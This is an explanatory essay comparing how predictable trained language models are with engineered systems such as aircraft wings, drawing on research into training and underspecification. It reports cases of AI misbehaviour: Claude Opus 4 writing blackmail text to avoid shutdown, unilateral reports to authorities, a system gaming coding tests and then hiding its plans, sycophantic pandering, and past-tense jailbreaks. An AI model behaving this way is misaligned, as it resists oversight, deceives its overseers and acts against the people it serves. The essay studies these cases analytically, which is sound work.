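# Trained rather than designed: whether learned AI systems can be predicted the way engineered ones are

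## How a model is trained and what engineering prediction involves

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are programs whose behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers that no person wrote. Developers set up a procedure that adjusts these numbers until the program scores well at some task. By contrast, engineers decide what each part of an aircraft or reactor is for before it is built, and they can use the drawings and tested theory to predict a good deal about how the finished product will behave.

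Researchers disagree about whether anyone can predict how a language model will behave the way engineers predict how an aircraft will. Some think training removes the basis for such predictions. Others answer that language models are products of engineering like any other, that engineers never predicted very much from drawings alone, or that testing a model and studying its internals can supply the missing basis.

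In a *designed system*, a person gives each part a function before anyone builds the system. A *trained system* gets its working details from an optimization process run on data or feedback. *Engineering-style prediction* means deriving how a product will behave, before anyone uses it, from its specification, its parts and tested theory.

### Weights, loss and one update by hand

Researchers call the adjustable numbers inside a model its *weights*. The *loss* is a single number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are, and *gradient descent* is the procedure that repeatedly nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The whole idea fits into a model with two weights, and Google's *Linear regression*, a lesson for beginners, uses one that predicts how many miles a car travels on a gallon of fuel from how heavy the car is:

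prediction = b + w × heaviness

The lesson uses the word "weight" only for w and calls b the "bias", but training adjusts both in the same way. The worked example in *Linear regression* has seven cars.

| Heaviness (thousands of pounds) | 3.5 | 3.69 | 3.44 | 3.43 | 4.34 | 4.42 | 2.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles per gallon | 18 | 15 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 24 |

Training starts with w = 0 and b = 0, so the model predicts zero miles per gallon for every car. We define the loss as the average of the squared errors, which here is 2,126 / 7, or about 303.7.

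Next comes the slope of the loss, meaning how fast the loss would change if one of the two numbers rose a little. To get the slope for w, take each car's error (prediction minus truth), double it, multiply it by the car's heaviness, and average over the seven cars. The answer is −119.7. The slope for b is the same sum without the heaviness, and comes to −34.3. Both slopes are negative, so raising either number would lower the loss. The update rule is

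new value = old value − η × slope

where η, the *learning rate*, is a small number that a person picks. With η = 0.01:

w = 0 − 0.01 × (−119.7) = 1.197

b = 0 − 0.01 × (−34.3) = 0.343

The loss falls from 303.7 to 170.8. That is one complete update, and training consists of doing it again many times over.

The new value of w is positive, so the model now wrongly predicts that heavier cars go further on a gallon. The procedure uses no knowledge of cars, and the first update raised w because, with b still at zero, that was the quickest way to increase all the predictions. The best straight line through these seven cars has w = −4.57 and b = 33.6, with a loss of about 1.5, and gradient descent gets there after thousands more updates.

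The loss surface of a straight-line model is a bowl with one bottom, so the descent can end in only one place. One can also skip the descent and solve for the best line directly. Konkuk University's *Lab2-1. Linear Regression via Gradient Descent* points out that neural networks have no such direct solution. Where a loss surface has several low places, too large a step can carry the descent out of one and into another, which Towson University's *Gradient Descent* illustrates with pictures. The finished weights can therefore depend on the descent's starting point and step size, as well as on the data.

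Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights anyone can download, has 405 billion of them. *A Full Description of an LLM*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains how they fit together. Text enters as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words, from a vocabulary of 128,256. Each token has its own row of 16,384 numbers, so these rows alone contain about 2.1 billion weights. The rows for the input text then pass through 126 layers, each of which mixes information between tokens and transforms the result. The last layer produces 128,256 probabilities, one for each token that might come next. Meta's engineers chose all of these sizes, and gradient descent then set the values of the weights, using 15.6 trillion tokens of text and about 4 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. The row for the word "right" begins −0.00089,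 0.0109, 0.0010, −0.0043, and nobody knows what any of those four numbers represents.

### Pre-training and post-training

Developers adjust the weights in stages. In *pre-training* they feed the model a large body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts each next token. In *post-training* they keep adjusting the same weights towards behaviour they want, such as following instructions or finishing a task. Few developers publish the details, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents six models along with their data, code and training logs.

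The largest of the six has about 375 billion weights, and its pre-training used 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific writing and material in many languages. There were 450,000 updates, each using about 34 million tokens. Much of the recipe came from experiments on small models. To set the learning rate, the team trained models of several sizes at many different rates, found that the best rate was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of weights, and applied that rule to larger models. To set the number of tokens per update, they tested a scaled-down version of their first choice against half that amount on three small models. Halving cut the final training loss by 2.7 to 5.1 percent. On text held back from training, the improvement was only 1.1 and 0.4 percent for two of the models, and the third did very slightly worse, but the team still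 decided to halve the number of tokens per update.

During the large run, the loss occasionally jumped. The team usually resumed from the latest saved copy of the weights, but forty times it went back further. In one stretch, near update 199,555 of the first phase, the loss rose from about 0.9 to about 18. The team resumed from update 199,500 several times, and the loss spiked again in nearly the same place. Returning to update 196,000 got the run past that point, but new spikes appeared a little further on, and the team restarted from one saved copy more than forty times before a deeper rollback solved the problem. The team also checked whether the size of the slopes could be used to predict a spike. It gave a warning only in the last ten updates, so close to the spike that the rise may have been part of it.

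A middle stage of about 1.9 trillion tokens kept the same objective but used more carefully chosen text and much longer documents. For post-training, the team trained five separate versions of the model, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when it should. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task in a sandbox or with a simulated user, a checking program scores the outcome, and an update makes successful behaviour more likely. Merging the five sets of weights into one took a few minutes and kept most of what each had gained. The team evaluated the merged model and found gaps, including trouble with unfamiliar formats in the software that runs AI agents, so they gave it a final round of training on worked demonstrations.

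### What people choose and what nobody chooses

People make a great many decisions in all this. Leaving aside the hardware, they choose

- the architecture: how many layers, how wide, and which arithmetic operations connect them;
- the data, and how much of each kind;
- the objective, which is next-token prediction at first and success at tasks later on;
- the feedback, including what the checking program counts as a success;
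- the learning rate, the number of tokens per update and the recipe for the random starting values;
- the stopping point, and which saved copy to keep.

Some of these choices have a theory behind them, and others worked better than the alternatives. Llama's layers use a component called SwiGLU, which researchers picked after trying many variants. The paper that introduced SwiGLU, quoted in *If Anyone Builds It*, attributes the success of such designs to "divine benevolence".

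Nobody chooses a model's weights or the computations they carry out. OpenAI writes in *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott compares language models with a toaster oven. He doesn't know exactly how a toaster oven works, but he assumes that someone does. The people who train a language model know what they trained it to do and what arithmetic it performs, but no one can explain how that arithmetic produces its behaviour the way an engineer could explain a toaster oven.

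Language models are hard to predict even when their weights are public. Anyone with the disk space can download all 758 gigabytes of the largest K2-Horizon model. But Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that a researcher can read every weight, record how every internal component responds to a prompt, and be no closer to predicting the response to a new one. The researcher could run the model on the new prompt, but that would only test it on that prompt, not predict its response.

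### One requirement, from the aircraft to a bolt and back

OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* contrasts neural networks with cars, which engineers can design, assess and fix based on what they know about the components. An airliner's wing is a better example to examine in detail, because the rules are public and the tests are well documented.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires an airliner's structure to support the *limit load*, the largest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending. The structure must also support the *ultimate load*, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds without failing. *airbus a380 wing static testing* (2009), an aviation blog post, gives the limit for transport aircraft during manoeuvres as between 2.5 and 3.8 times the force of gravity. At 2.5, the wings of a hypothetical 100-tonne airliner must carry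 250 tonnes without lasting damage and 375 tonnes without breaking.

Each wing has to carry half of the 375 tonnes. Engineers work out how that lift is spread along the wing and how much it bends the structure at each point, then use this to calculate the force in the spar, the long beam that carries most of the load. If a joint in the spar must transfer 2 million newtons through 40 bolts, each bolt has to hold 50,000 newtons on average (the bolts at the ends of a row carry more, and engineers calculate that too). The requirement on the aircraft therefore sets a requirement on each bolt, and someone can follow the same steps back to find out why the bolt is that thick. This ability to link each part to the requirement it serves, and back, is called *traceability*. Aviation rules require it, which causes difficulty when the part is a trained one.

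Engineers gather the evidence in the other direction, from materials up to the whole aircraft. Benjamin Cosgrove, an engineer at Boeing, described the sequence in *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation* (1994). Before using a new material in a design, engineers test samples from many batches for strength, fatigue, corrosion and the speed at which cracks grow. They then run qualification tests on components, followed by ground and flight tests of the aircraft. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, names the levels of structure in its guidance *Proof of Structure* (2014): the *detail* (such as a joint), the *sub-component* (a section of spar), the *component* (a wing) and the full-scale article.

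Engineers cannot rely on tests alone, because there are too many load conditions to break a new wing for each. The list in the eCFR, the online edition of the same rulebook, includes gusts, rolling, yawing, engine failure, landing on one wheel unit, braking, towing and ditching. Most of the proof is therefore calculation, and engineers use tests to check whether the calculations are reliable. Under the FAA guidance, standard formulas count as reliable where the path of the load through the structure is well defined, but computer models of complex modern airframes count as reliable only after full-scale tests have confirmed them.

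The further a design departs from earlier ones, the more testing it needs. If a manufacturer makes an existing aircraft heavier and thickens some of the metal to match, the old tests may be enough. Changing the rib spacing may require some new tests. If the materials or load paths are significantly different, the manufacturer normally has to test large assemblies up to ultimate load.

In February 2006, Airbus tested whether the A380's wing could bear its ultimate load, which is 1.5 times the limit load it had already held. The wing broke between the engine mountings at 1.45 times the limit load, after its tip had moved more than 24 feet, as reported in AVweb's *Is The A380 Ready For Prime Time?*. It failed the test by 3.3 percent, but the result was rather good evidence for the engineers' calculations. These had indicated that the wing had no strength to spare at ultimate load, according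 to HeraldNet's *A380 wing tests*, and had predicted the breaking point to within 3 percent, according to AINonline's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006).

Noël Forgeard, who then co-led Airbus's parent company, told reporters that no one would repeat the test. "We have enough elements to prove that the wing is good," he said in Flight International. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Airbus strengthened the structure, and regulators certified the aircraft without requiring the company to break a second wing, as a contributor to a system-safety mailing list recounts in *QF 32 and the Airbus A380*. Regulators could accept the strengthened wing without a test because the calculation, corrected by the first test, covered it.

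Margins, such as the factor of 1.5, and backup parts cover some of what the calculation misses. Cosgrove describes duplicate hydraulic and electrical systems, and backup load paths that take over when a structural member cracks. Cosgrove also describes an analysis showing that the chance of losing the aircraft to any failure or combination of failures is one in a billion or less. To do that analysis, someone must be able to list the parts and the ways each can fail.

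### Three prediction tasks

People who ask whether an AI model is predictable may have any of three tasks in mind:

- **(a)** to say what a model not yet trained will be like;
- **(b)** to say what a finished model will do on inputs like those already tested;
- **(c)** to say what it will do in conditions unlike any tested.

The seven-car example shows that success at some of these tasks does not guarantee success at others. Task (a) is easy for a straight-line model, at least for the loss, because the loss has a single minimum that anyone with the data can compute. Task (b) goes well too. The cars weigh between 2,370 and 4,420 pounds, and for a new car of 3,000 pounds the fitted line predicts a sensible 19.9 miles per gallon. For a truck of 8,000 pounds, however, it predicts −3.0, which is impossible. No test on ordinary cars would have revealed this failure. A person could foresee it only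 by reading the model's two weights and noticing that the line must cross zero somewhere, and nobody can yet fully read the weights of a model that has 375 billion of them.

*K2-Horizon* includes a full-scale example of each task. Four of its models, trained on the same text with their settings scaled together, had loss curves of nearly the same shape. Such regularities, which researchers call *scaling laws* once they are fitted, are the main resource for task (a). Benchmark scores are used for task (b). The merged model's trouble with unfamiliar agent formats belongs to task (c), and the team found this problem by running the model.

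Engineers can rely largely on one body of theory to predict a wing's breaking load before the wing is built, match test-rig results to within a few percent, and predict the effects of gusts that no rig has applied. With a trained model, success at one of these tasks does not imply success at another. A forecast of the loss does not specify which behaviours will produce it, and many different internal computations could produce a good record on familiar inputs but give different results on unfamiliar ones.

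## The view that training removes the basis for engineering prediction

Some researchers and campaigners think that engineering-style prediction fails for trained systems because of how they are made. No single author sets out the whole argument, but its parts fit together in five steps.

1. Nobody specifies the mechanisms. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, told VandeHei and Allen (2026), for *Behind the Curtain*, that "you're sort of growing it".
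2. Optimization keeps whatever scores well, whether or not a person could follow how it works. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writes that nothing about how models learn or run is "optimized in the slightest to be legible to humans". Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.
3. Many different mechanisms score equally well. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process *underspecified* when it could produce many models that do equally well on data held back from training.
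4. Which mechanism a model contains determines what it does in new conditions. Models with equal scores "can behave very differently in deployment domains", according to the same paper.
5. Good test results and good intentions therefore do not justify engineering-style prediction. A neural network that passes a test, writes Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, "has only passed that test case, and nothing more".

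Not everyone quoted here accepts the conclusion. D'Amour and colleagues supply much of the evidence for steps 3 and 4, but they recommend better tests and extra constraints on training rather than giving up on prediction.

### Deep Blue

Yudkowsky and Soares gave the argument its slogan in a chapter called "Grown, Not Crafted". The chapter's online companion, which has the same title, warns that AIs "violate many assumptions that people usually take for granted" about human inventions. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* contrasts today's AI models with Deep Blue, the IBM chess machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Yudkowsky and Soares write that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change the program's behaviour. They estimate that researchers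 so far understand AI models less than a thousandth as well, though they admit that they did not calculate the figure.

Deep Blue's builders certainly knew what its main parts were for. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who helped build it, credit its success to a chip that searched through possible moves, a system for running many searches in parallel, extra-deep searches of some lines of play, a function for scoring positions and a database of grandmaster games. *DT eval tune* describes the scoring function of Deep Thought, the machine that came before Deep Blue:

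score of position P = A₁ × F₁(P) + A₂ × F₂(P) + …

Each F is a feature of the position, such as the number of white pawns minus the number of black pawns, and each A is how much that feature counts. Deep Thought used about 100 features. Its team tuned the A values by fitting them to the winners' moves in 868 grandmaster games, rather than picking every one by hand. But the team had decided what each value was for, and could predict without running the program that a higher value for pawns would make it give them up less often. Nobody can say anything comparable about −0.00089, the first number in Llama's row for the word "right".

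Knowing what the numbers meant did not allow the builders to predict Deep Blue's next move. To do that in their heads, they would have had to play chess well enough to beat Kasparov. But they could predict general facts, such as that it would never move a bishop like a knight. A safety engineer also mostly wants to know general facts, such as whether a model will ever help someone make a weapon, more than which words it will produce.

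### Worden's multiplication table

Robert Worden, of the Active Inference Institute, goes further than Yudkowsky and Soares. He argues that engineers construct a theory that predicts a device's output for any input, including inputs nobody has tested, and run tests mainly to check the theory. A steam locomotive is complicated, but it very rarely leaves its rails, so engineers who argue for its safety can ignore streets, fields and beaches.

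Worden then imagines a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. The program passes 120 tests. If it worked like a pocket calculator, engineers would have a short theory of how it multiplies, and the tests would support that theory for every pair of numbers. But the only available theory of this program is the table itself, and any entry that nobody has checked may be wrong.

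Worden thinks a large neural network is in the same position. The only theory of it is a list of billions of weights, and the only way to get a prediction from that list is to run the network on the exact input. Post-training cannot help, because it makes the theory more complicated. He denies that future engineers, or even a superintelligence, could overcome this. He concludes that engineers should enclose the network in a system they understand, which can block its outputs.

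The table example proves less than Worden thinks. Suppose the testers choose their 120 pairs of numbers at random. If the table were wrong for 2.5 percent of all pairs, it would pass every test less than 5 percent of the time. So if it does pass every test, the testers can be fairly confident that it is wrong for less than 2.5 percent of pairs, without any theory of the table. D'Amour and colleagues likewise say that a network's good score on held-out data works as a guarantee of average performance on future data from the same source.

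Worden allows that a neural network in a self-driving taxi may be safe if the taxi is expected to drive more safely than people do. He attributes the safety to the whole system, not to the network. But that expectation would presumably be extrapolated from trips the taxi had already made, and he says this kind of extrapolation is never possible.

Step 5 is therefore too strong for inputs like those already tested. It is more convincing for unfamiliar inputs and for failures that are rare but disastrous. An error rate just under 2.5 percent is far too high for aviation, where the target chance of losing an aircraft is one in a billion.

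### Milder versions

Amodei accepts the premises but draws a more hopeful conclusion. He quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, which roughly determine where a plant will grow but not its exact shape. Similarly, developers set the conditions of training but do not understand the mechanisms that result. Amodei writes that they therefore "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour they never intended, and struggle to rule it out. But he would bet strongly that within five to ten years researchers will be able to diagnose such problems reliably by looking inside models.

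The *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than 100 experts with advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, presents a cautious version of this view. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that developers "cannot always predict" which behaviours will emerge when they train a new model. They add that computer scientists cannot "yet" give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid specific harmful behaviours, whereas mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds. Neither statement implies that prediction is impossible, and the report also describes AI systems as becoming more reliable overall.

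*AI is a technology like wheat and horses* (Ruby, December 1, 2026) compares cars with wheat and horses for general readers. The engineer who designed a car could explain why each part is there. Wheat and horses are also technologies in Ruby's sense, as are dogs but not wolves, because people shaped them to suit human needs. However, nobody assembled a horse from parts the way people assemble a car.

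The comparison fits step 1 well but fits the conclusion poorly. Farmers have a fair idea of how a field of wheat will grow, and riders know a lot about horses, because people have very long experience with plants and animals that change slowly. AI developers release new models every few months, so they cannot assume they can predict a model as confidently as a farmer predicts a crop.

### How much training leaves open

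The first two steps need only small corrections. People do not specify the mechanisms, but in post-training they do aim at particular behaviours. Step 2 can make training sound more thorough than it is. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, describes training in *AI is found, not designed* as a search of all the possible settings of a network's weights, in which engineers are crafting "the process to find AI minds". Gradient descent tries very few of those settings, about 450,000 in the pre-training of the largest K2-Horizon model. It keeps what scores well among the settings it happens to reach.

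Steps 3 and 4 are easier to see in a toy case. Suppose a developer wants a model that reads three different digits and gives the largest. All the training examples happen to be in ascending order:

| Digits | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 9 |
| 0, 1, 4 | 4 |
| 3, 6, 8 | 8 |

Two simple rules, "give the largest digit" and "give the last digit", fit all of these examples. For the new list 7, 2, 5, the first rule gives 7 and the second gives 5. More training on ascending lists would not help, nor would testing on held-out ones, because the two rules agree on every ascending list.

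There are 720 ordered lists of three different digits, and 120 of them are in ascending order. Suppose the model trains on all 120 and gets them all right. The two rules still disagree on 480 of the other 600 lists. They are also only two of 3^720 possible rules, if a rule can be any way of picking one digit from each list. Training eliminates all but about one in 10^57 of these, which leaves 3^600, or about 10^286. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) turns this idea into a measure for real models. It finds the largest set of models that fit the training and validation data about equally well but make different predictions on new kinds of data, and measures that set as a share of all possible models.

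Someone who considered all the surviving rules equally likely would expect the model to get a third of the new lists right, the same as by guessing. But they are not equally likely. Nearly all of them are patternless lists of answers, and training procedures find some rules much more readily than others. Researchers call these tendencies *inductive biases*. *Norms at a Price* (2026) discusses a model that follows a norm unconditionally and one that follows it only under certain conditions, where the two behave identically throughout training. The training data cannot settle which of them a developer gets. According to the paper, "the inductive biases of architecture, optimizer, and pretraining do". (Whether such a model has aims of its own is a separate question.)

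Once somebody notices the mistake on 7, 2, 5, the developer can add unsorted lists to the training data. That eliminates "give the last digit", but not a rule that gives the largest digit except on a few lists that nobody has tried. *Norms at a Price* argues that real alignment training repeats this cycle, as developers detect failures, add them to the tests and retrain. Each round removes only the failures that someone can detect, so the well-hidden ones remain.

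### Evidence from repeated training runs

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same effect in the kinds of systems that companies use, including image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. They varied choices that should not matter, such as the *random seed*, the number that determines a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The resulting models had similar scores on ordinary held-out data. The researchers then gave them *stress tests*, which use specially chosen inputs to check for a particular behaviour. Some added noise to images, and others compared results for different groups of patients. In all the applications, the stress-test results depended on the arbitrary choices.

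Variation between random seeds is different from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues mention a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they thought were cancerous. Because the ink is a useful cue for any network trained on those pictures, one would expect every copy to fail in the same way, and a developer who had seen one copy fail could predict the rest. When the failure depends on the random seed, a developer who has studied one copy may still be wrong about the next.

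Those experiments date from 2020, and the evidence on language models since then is more mixed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-token predictions differed between models trained identically except for their seeds. The predictions converged sharply early in training, then diverged, and then slowly began to converge again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The predictions were also more similar for common words than for rare ones.

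That is somewhat encouraging, but people who accept the five steps already grant that different mechanisms produce similar outputs on familiar text. Evidence about the mechanisms themselves would be stronger. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares the internal structure of four small models trained with different seeds and finds "an astonishing degree of universality" at the large scale. The models differed in the details. One structure, which the paper calls the "spacing fin", went through different stages of development in different models.

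The largest such collection here is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which contains fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes. The extra seeds let the researchers identify some runs as outliers, which suggests that most runs were fairly alike. Their biggest model had 410 million weights, and the largest K2-Horizon model has about 900 times as many. It is still unclear how much the seed matters in the best current models, because repeating the exercise with them would be extremely expensive. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing just one at hundreds of millions of dollars.

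Bengio and colleagues describe a study that gives better evidence that equal scores can hide different behaviour in large models. Researchers trained language models further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. Someone who had only the benchmark scores would have missed the change. The result is not evidence about random seeds, though, because the researchers deliberately changed the training.

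### From "nobody designed it" to "nobody can predict it"

Even if the first four steps are all true, the conclusion does not follow. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, although nobody designed the solar system. Similarly, anyone with the data on the seven cars can calculate the slope of −4.57 in the model of fuel economy before training begins, although nobody chose it. Designing a system also does not guarantee that people can predict it. A person can specify every part of a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from another, but tiny differences in how someone releases it soon make its swing impossible to predict.

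Training removes one thing engineers use to predict a system's behavior, the specification of each part's function. The parts remain, and anyone who has the weights can read them. Step 5 follows only if no tested theory connects the weights, or the training that produced them, to how the model will behave in new conditions. Without that premise, the argument shows only that developers must base their predictions on something other than a design.

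Optimists need a further premise. A developer who checks a model against some requirements usually hopes that it will also meet others that nobody has checked. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends a standard mathematical account of learning from examples to cover this situation. Any guarantee about the unchecked requirements has to rest on assumptions about how they relate to the checked ones. In the toy case, a developer who predicts 7 for the list 7, 2, 5 is assuming that training favours "largest" over "last". Engineers who predict how a wing will respond to an untested gust also assume that the metal will obey the same laws as it did on the test rig, but they have far more evidence for that assumption than AI developers have for theirs.

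### Ignorance now or impossibility in principle

The premise that developers lack a good theory of their models is well supported as a claim about the present. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. They also cite a finding that people could get around a model's safety training by rewording a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that a developer with a good theory of the model would have predicted.

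Worden's claim that no tractable theory can ever exist is much harder to defend. He assumes that a theory of a network would have to list its weights, but theories often describe a system without describing each of its parts. The steam in his locomotive contains far more molecules than any network has weights, and engineers predict its pressure without tracking individual molecules. Molecules of steam are interchangeable and weights are not, so averaging may not work as well for networks. This difference is a reason to doubt that a theory will be easy to find, but it does not prove that none exists.

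A language model also cannot be much like the multiplication table, with a separate answer stored for each prompt. Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows about 10^511 possible prompts of 100 tokens, and the model has only 405 billion weights. The same weights must therefore perform computations that apply to vast numbers of prompts. This means the model has some structure to find, though it may be too complicated for people to describe usefully.

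*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) takes the opposite view to Worden's. It argues that a mathematical theory of the learning process is already emerging, and proposes calling it "learning mechanics". The theory would use calculations from first principles to closely predict experimental results. Much of it does not exist yet, as the title's future tense suggests, and a theory that predicts how learning proceeds would not necessarily predict what a finished model will do in an unfamiliar situation. But researchers are making progress on something that Worden considers impossible.

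James Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, separates two claims that are often combined in the term "black box": that nobody can look inside a model, and that nobody yet fully understands what is there. The first is true for people who can only send a model text and read its replies. Anyone with the weights can examine the model's internal state layer by layer, so for them only the second is true. Henry considers this ordinary for a young field and compares it with research on the worm *C. elegans*. That comparison offers limited reassurance, because biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the worm's 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why.

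## The view that trained models are engineered products and predictable enough

People who call language models engineered products usually accept that nobody can read the weights as a blueprint. Some argue that developers steer the result by choosing what goes into training, even though they never write the weights. Others point out that developers can inspect, alter and rerun a model in ways that a breeder can't with an animal or a doctor with a patient. Still others argue that people already predict how many products will behave from their track record, without knowing how they work. Each argument could be right even if the other two are wrong.

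### Control of what goes in

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, two AI researchers, put the risk of human extinction from AI at only about 1 percent in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". They compare training a model with raising a child. Parents set examples and give rewards and punishments, but these have to work through drives that evolution gave the child, and some children do the opposite of what their parents want just to rebel. AI developers, by contrast, define the rewards themselves. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes their conclusion: "When it comes to AIs, we are the innate reward system." Belrose and Pope also say that developers fully control a model's "sensory environment", which for a language model is the text it receives.

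Earlier that year, Pope had published a long list of objections to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner, which suggests that a trained mind could turn out very unlike ours. Pope thinks this picture is misleading because few learning procedures work well, developers mostly use text from the same web crawls, and the procedure and data largely determine the result. He points to a method that trains a network of about 30 million weights while allowing the weights to move in only 40 directions. He concedes that ordinary training, which adjusts every weight separately, is much less restricted.

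This is a fair objection to anyone who simply counts possibilities. But for the ascending lists, "give the largest digit" and "give the last digit" are both simple rules that training might well reach, and narrowing the set of possible rules helps only if it excludes one of them. D'Amour and colleagues trained models on the same data with the same procedure, and the models still behaved differently under stress tests.

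Pope's more useful claim is that developers can instil a behaviour roughly to the extent that they have examples of it. Yudkowsky had suggested the hard test of getting an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world as a side effect. Pope replied that there are roughly zero examples of anyone copying a strawberry, but a great many of people following instructions, doing research and treating each other decently. If he is right, developers can expect training to work well for ordinary helpfulness, but much less well in situations that nobody has been in before, where prediction is hardest anyway.

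Eryk Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, also emphasises what developers control, but he does so to criticise AI companies. In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that they make their products sound more mysterious than they are. He calls training data, safety measures and hidden instructions "design decisions". The chatbot Grok, for instance, owed its distinctive character to one line asking for "truthful and based insights" in its *system prompt*, the text a developer places ahead of whatever the user types.

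Salvaggio applies the same reasoning to a test that alarmed many journalists. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at a fictional company, with emails that showed an engineer planned to shut it down and implied he was cheating on his spouse. In 84 percent of cases the model's text described blackmail. Salvaggio is not surprised, because the prompt supplied a threat and a compromising secret, and left blackmail or shutdown as the only options. In another experiment, researchers told Claude to "act boldly" in service of its values and gave it records from an imaginary drug trial. It wrote emails reporting fraud to the government and to a news site. In both cases, he says, the model produced text that matched the text it was given.

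He offers these explanations after the fact, though. Someone who read the first prompt in advance might have guessed that blackmail was likely, but Anthropic had also trained the model to avoid harming people, which should have made blackmail less likely. Even someone who knew every input would have had to work out which would have the stronger effect, and how often. Anthropic got the 84 percent figure by running the model.

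Belrose and Pope face a similar difficulty with *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get a model to break its developer's rules. They argue that jailbreaks don't show AI is hard to control, because a jailbreak is itself a way of controlling an AI. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher who commented on Byrnes's essay, found this hard to follow. The developer wanted a model that would never say anything racist, but it takes little effort to find an input that makes it do so. The user is then controlling the model in a way the developer tried to prevent. Developers fully control a model's input during training and testing, but after release most of its input comes from users and websites.

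*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), based on a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, takes a more cautious position. It organises AI development around a "classic safety engineering framework": specify the behaviour, design a system that meets the specification, then verify that it does. It presents this as a research programme and describes problems with each of the choices that the control argument relies on.

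- **Objective.** A chatbot trained to say things that users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.
- **Feedback.** One AI system looked for ways to pass tests of its programming work without solving the problems. When its developer trained it to avoid such plans, it learned to hide them.
- **Data.** Pre-training datasets are so large that developers struggle to curate them. Researchers have found that harmful text in the data sometimes makes the resulting model less safe and sometimes makes it safer.

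The finding about harmful text is a particular problem for the control argument. Developers can decide whether to leave harmful text in, but if they don't know whether that will help or hurt, controlling the data doesn't let them predict the result.

Song and colleagues also describe attempts to build AI systems with guarantees. One idea is to extract some of what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code that a computer can then prove correct. They expect this to work for only part of what a network knows. Similarly, a physicist who has worked out how to steer a rocket can usually write a program to do it, but she could not write down how she recognises her mother.

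### Access to every weight

Belrose and Pope call AIs "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes". Soares took this as a claim about understanding and replied in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on". Pope answered that Soares had missed the point, which had almost nothing to do with understanding. He argued that someone who can see the weights can optimise them far more effectively than someone who cannot, even with no idea how the system works.

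Someone who could adjust each of the 405 billion weights in Llama 3.1 but could see only the loss would need 405 billion runs to work out a single update, because they would have to nudge each weight in turn and run the model again. Someone who can also see the arithmetic that connects the weights to the output can work backwards from the error and find how the loss changes with every weight, using roughly as much computation as three runs. Nobody can do anything like this to a brain. Byrnes notes that researchers cannot even measure all of a mouse's neurons in real time.

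Developers can also repeat experiments exactly, which a doctor comparing a drug with a placebo in one patient cannot do. A developer can restore a model to its earlier state, change one sentence of the prompt and run it again, and the model will have no memory of the first attempt. Belrose adds that developers can interrupt a model's reasoning, return it to an earlier point or force it to explain itself in plain language.

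The explanations are not always reliable. In *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, Gyges describes research on how a language model adds two numbers. The model's explanation was that it had carried the digits in the normal way, but its internal computation worked quite differently. Developers do have the other advantages, and even Marks, who is more pessimistic than Belrose and Pope, agrees.

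They mostly provide control, which can reduce the need for prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting when somebody will open the door. But it needs a thermometer in the room, and developers can likewise correct only the behaviour they can observe. The slopes indicate how to improve the model on the examples it is given, but carry no information about examples it hasn't been given.

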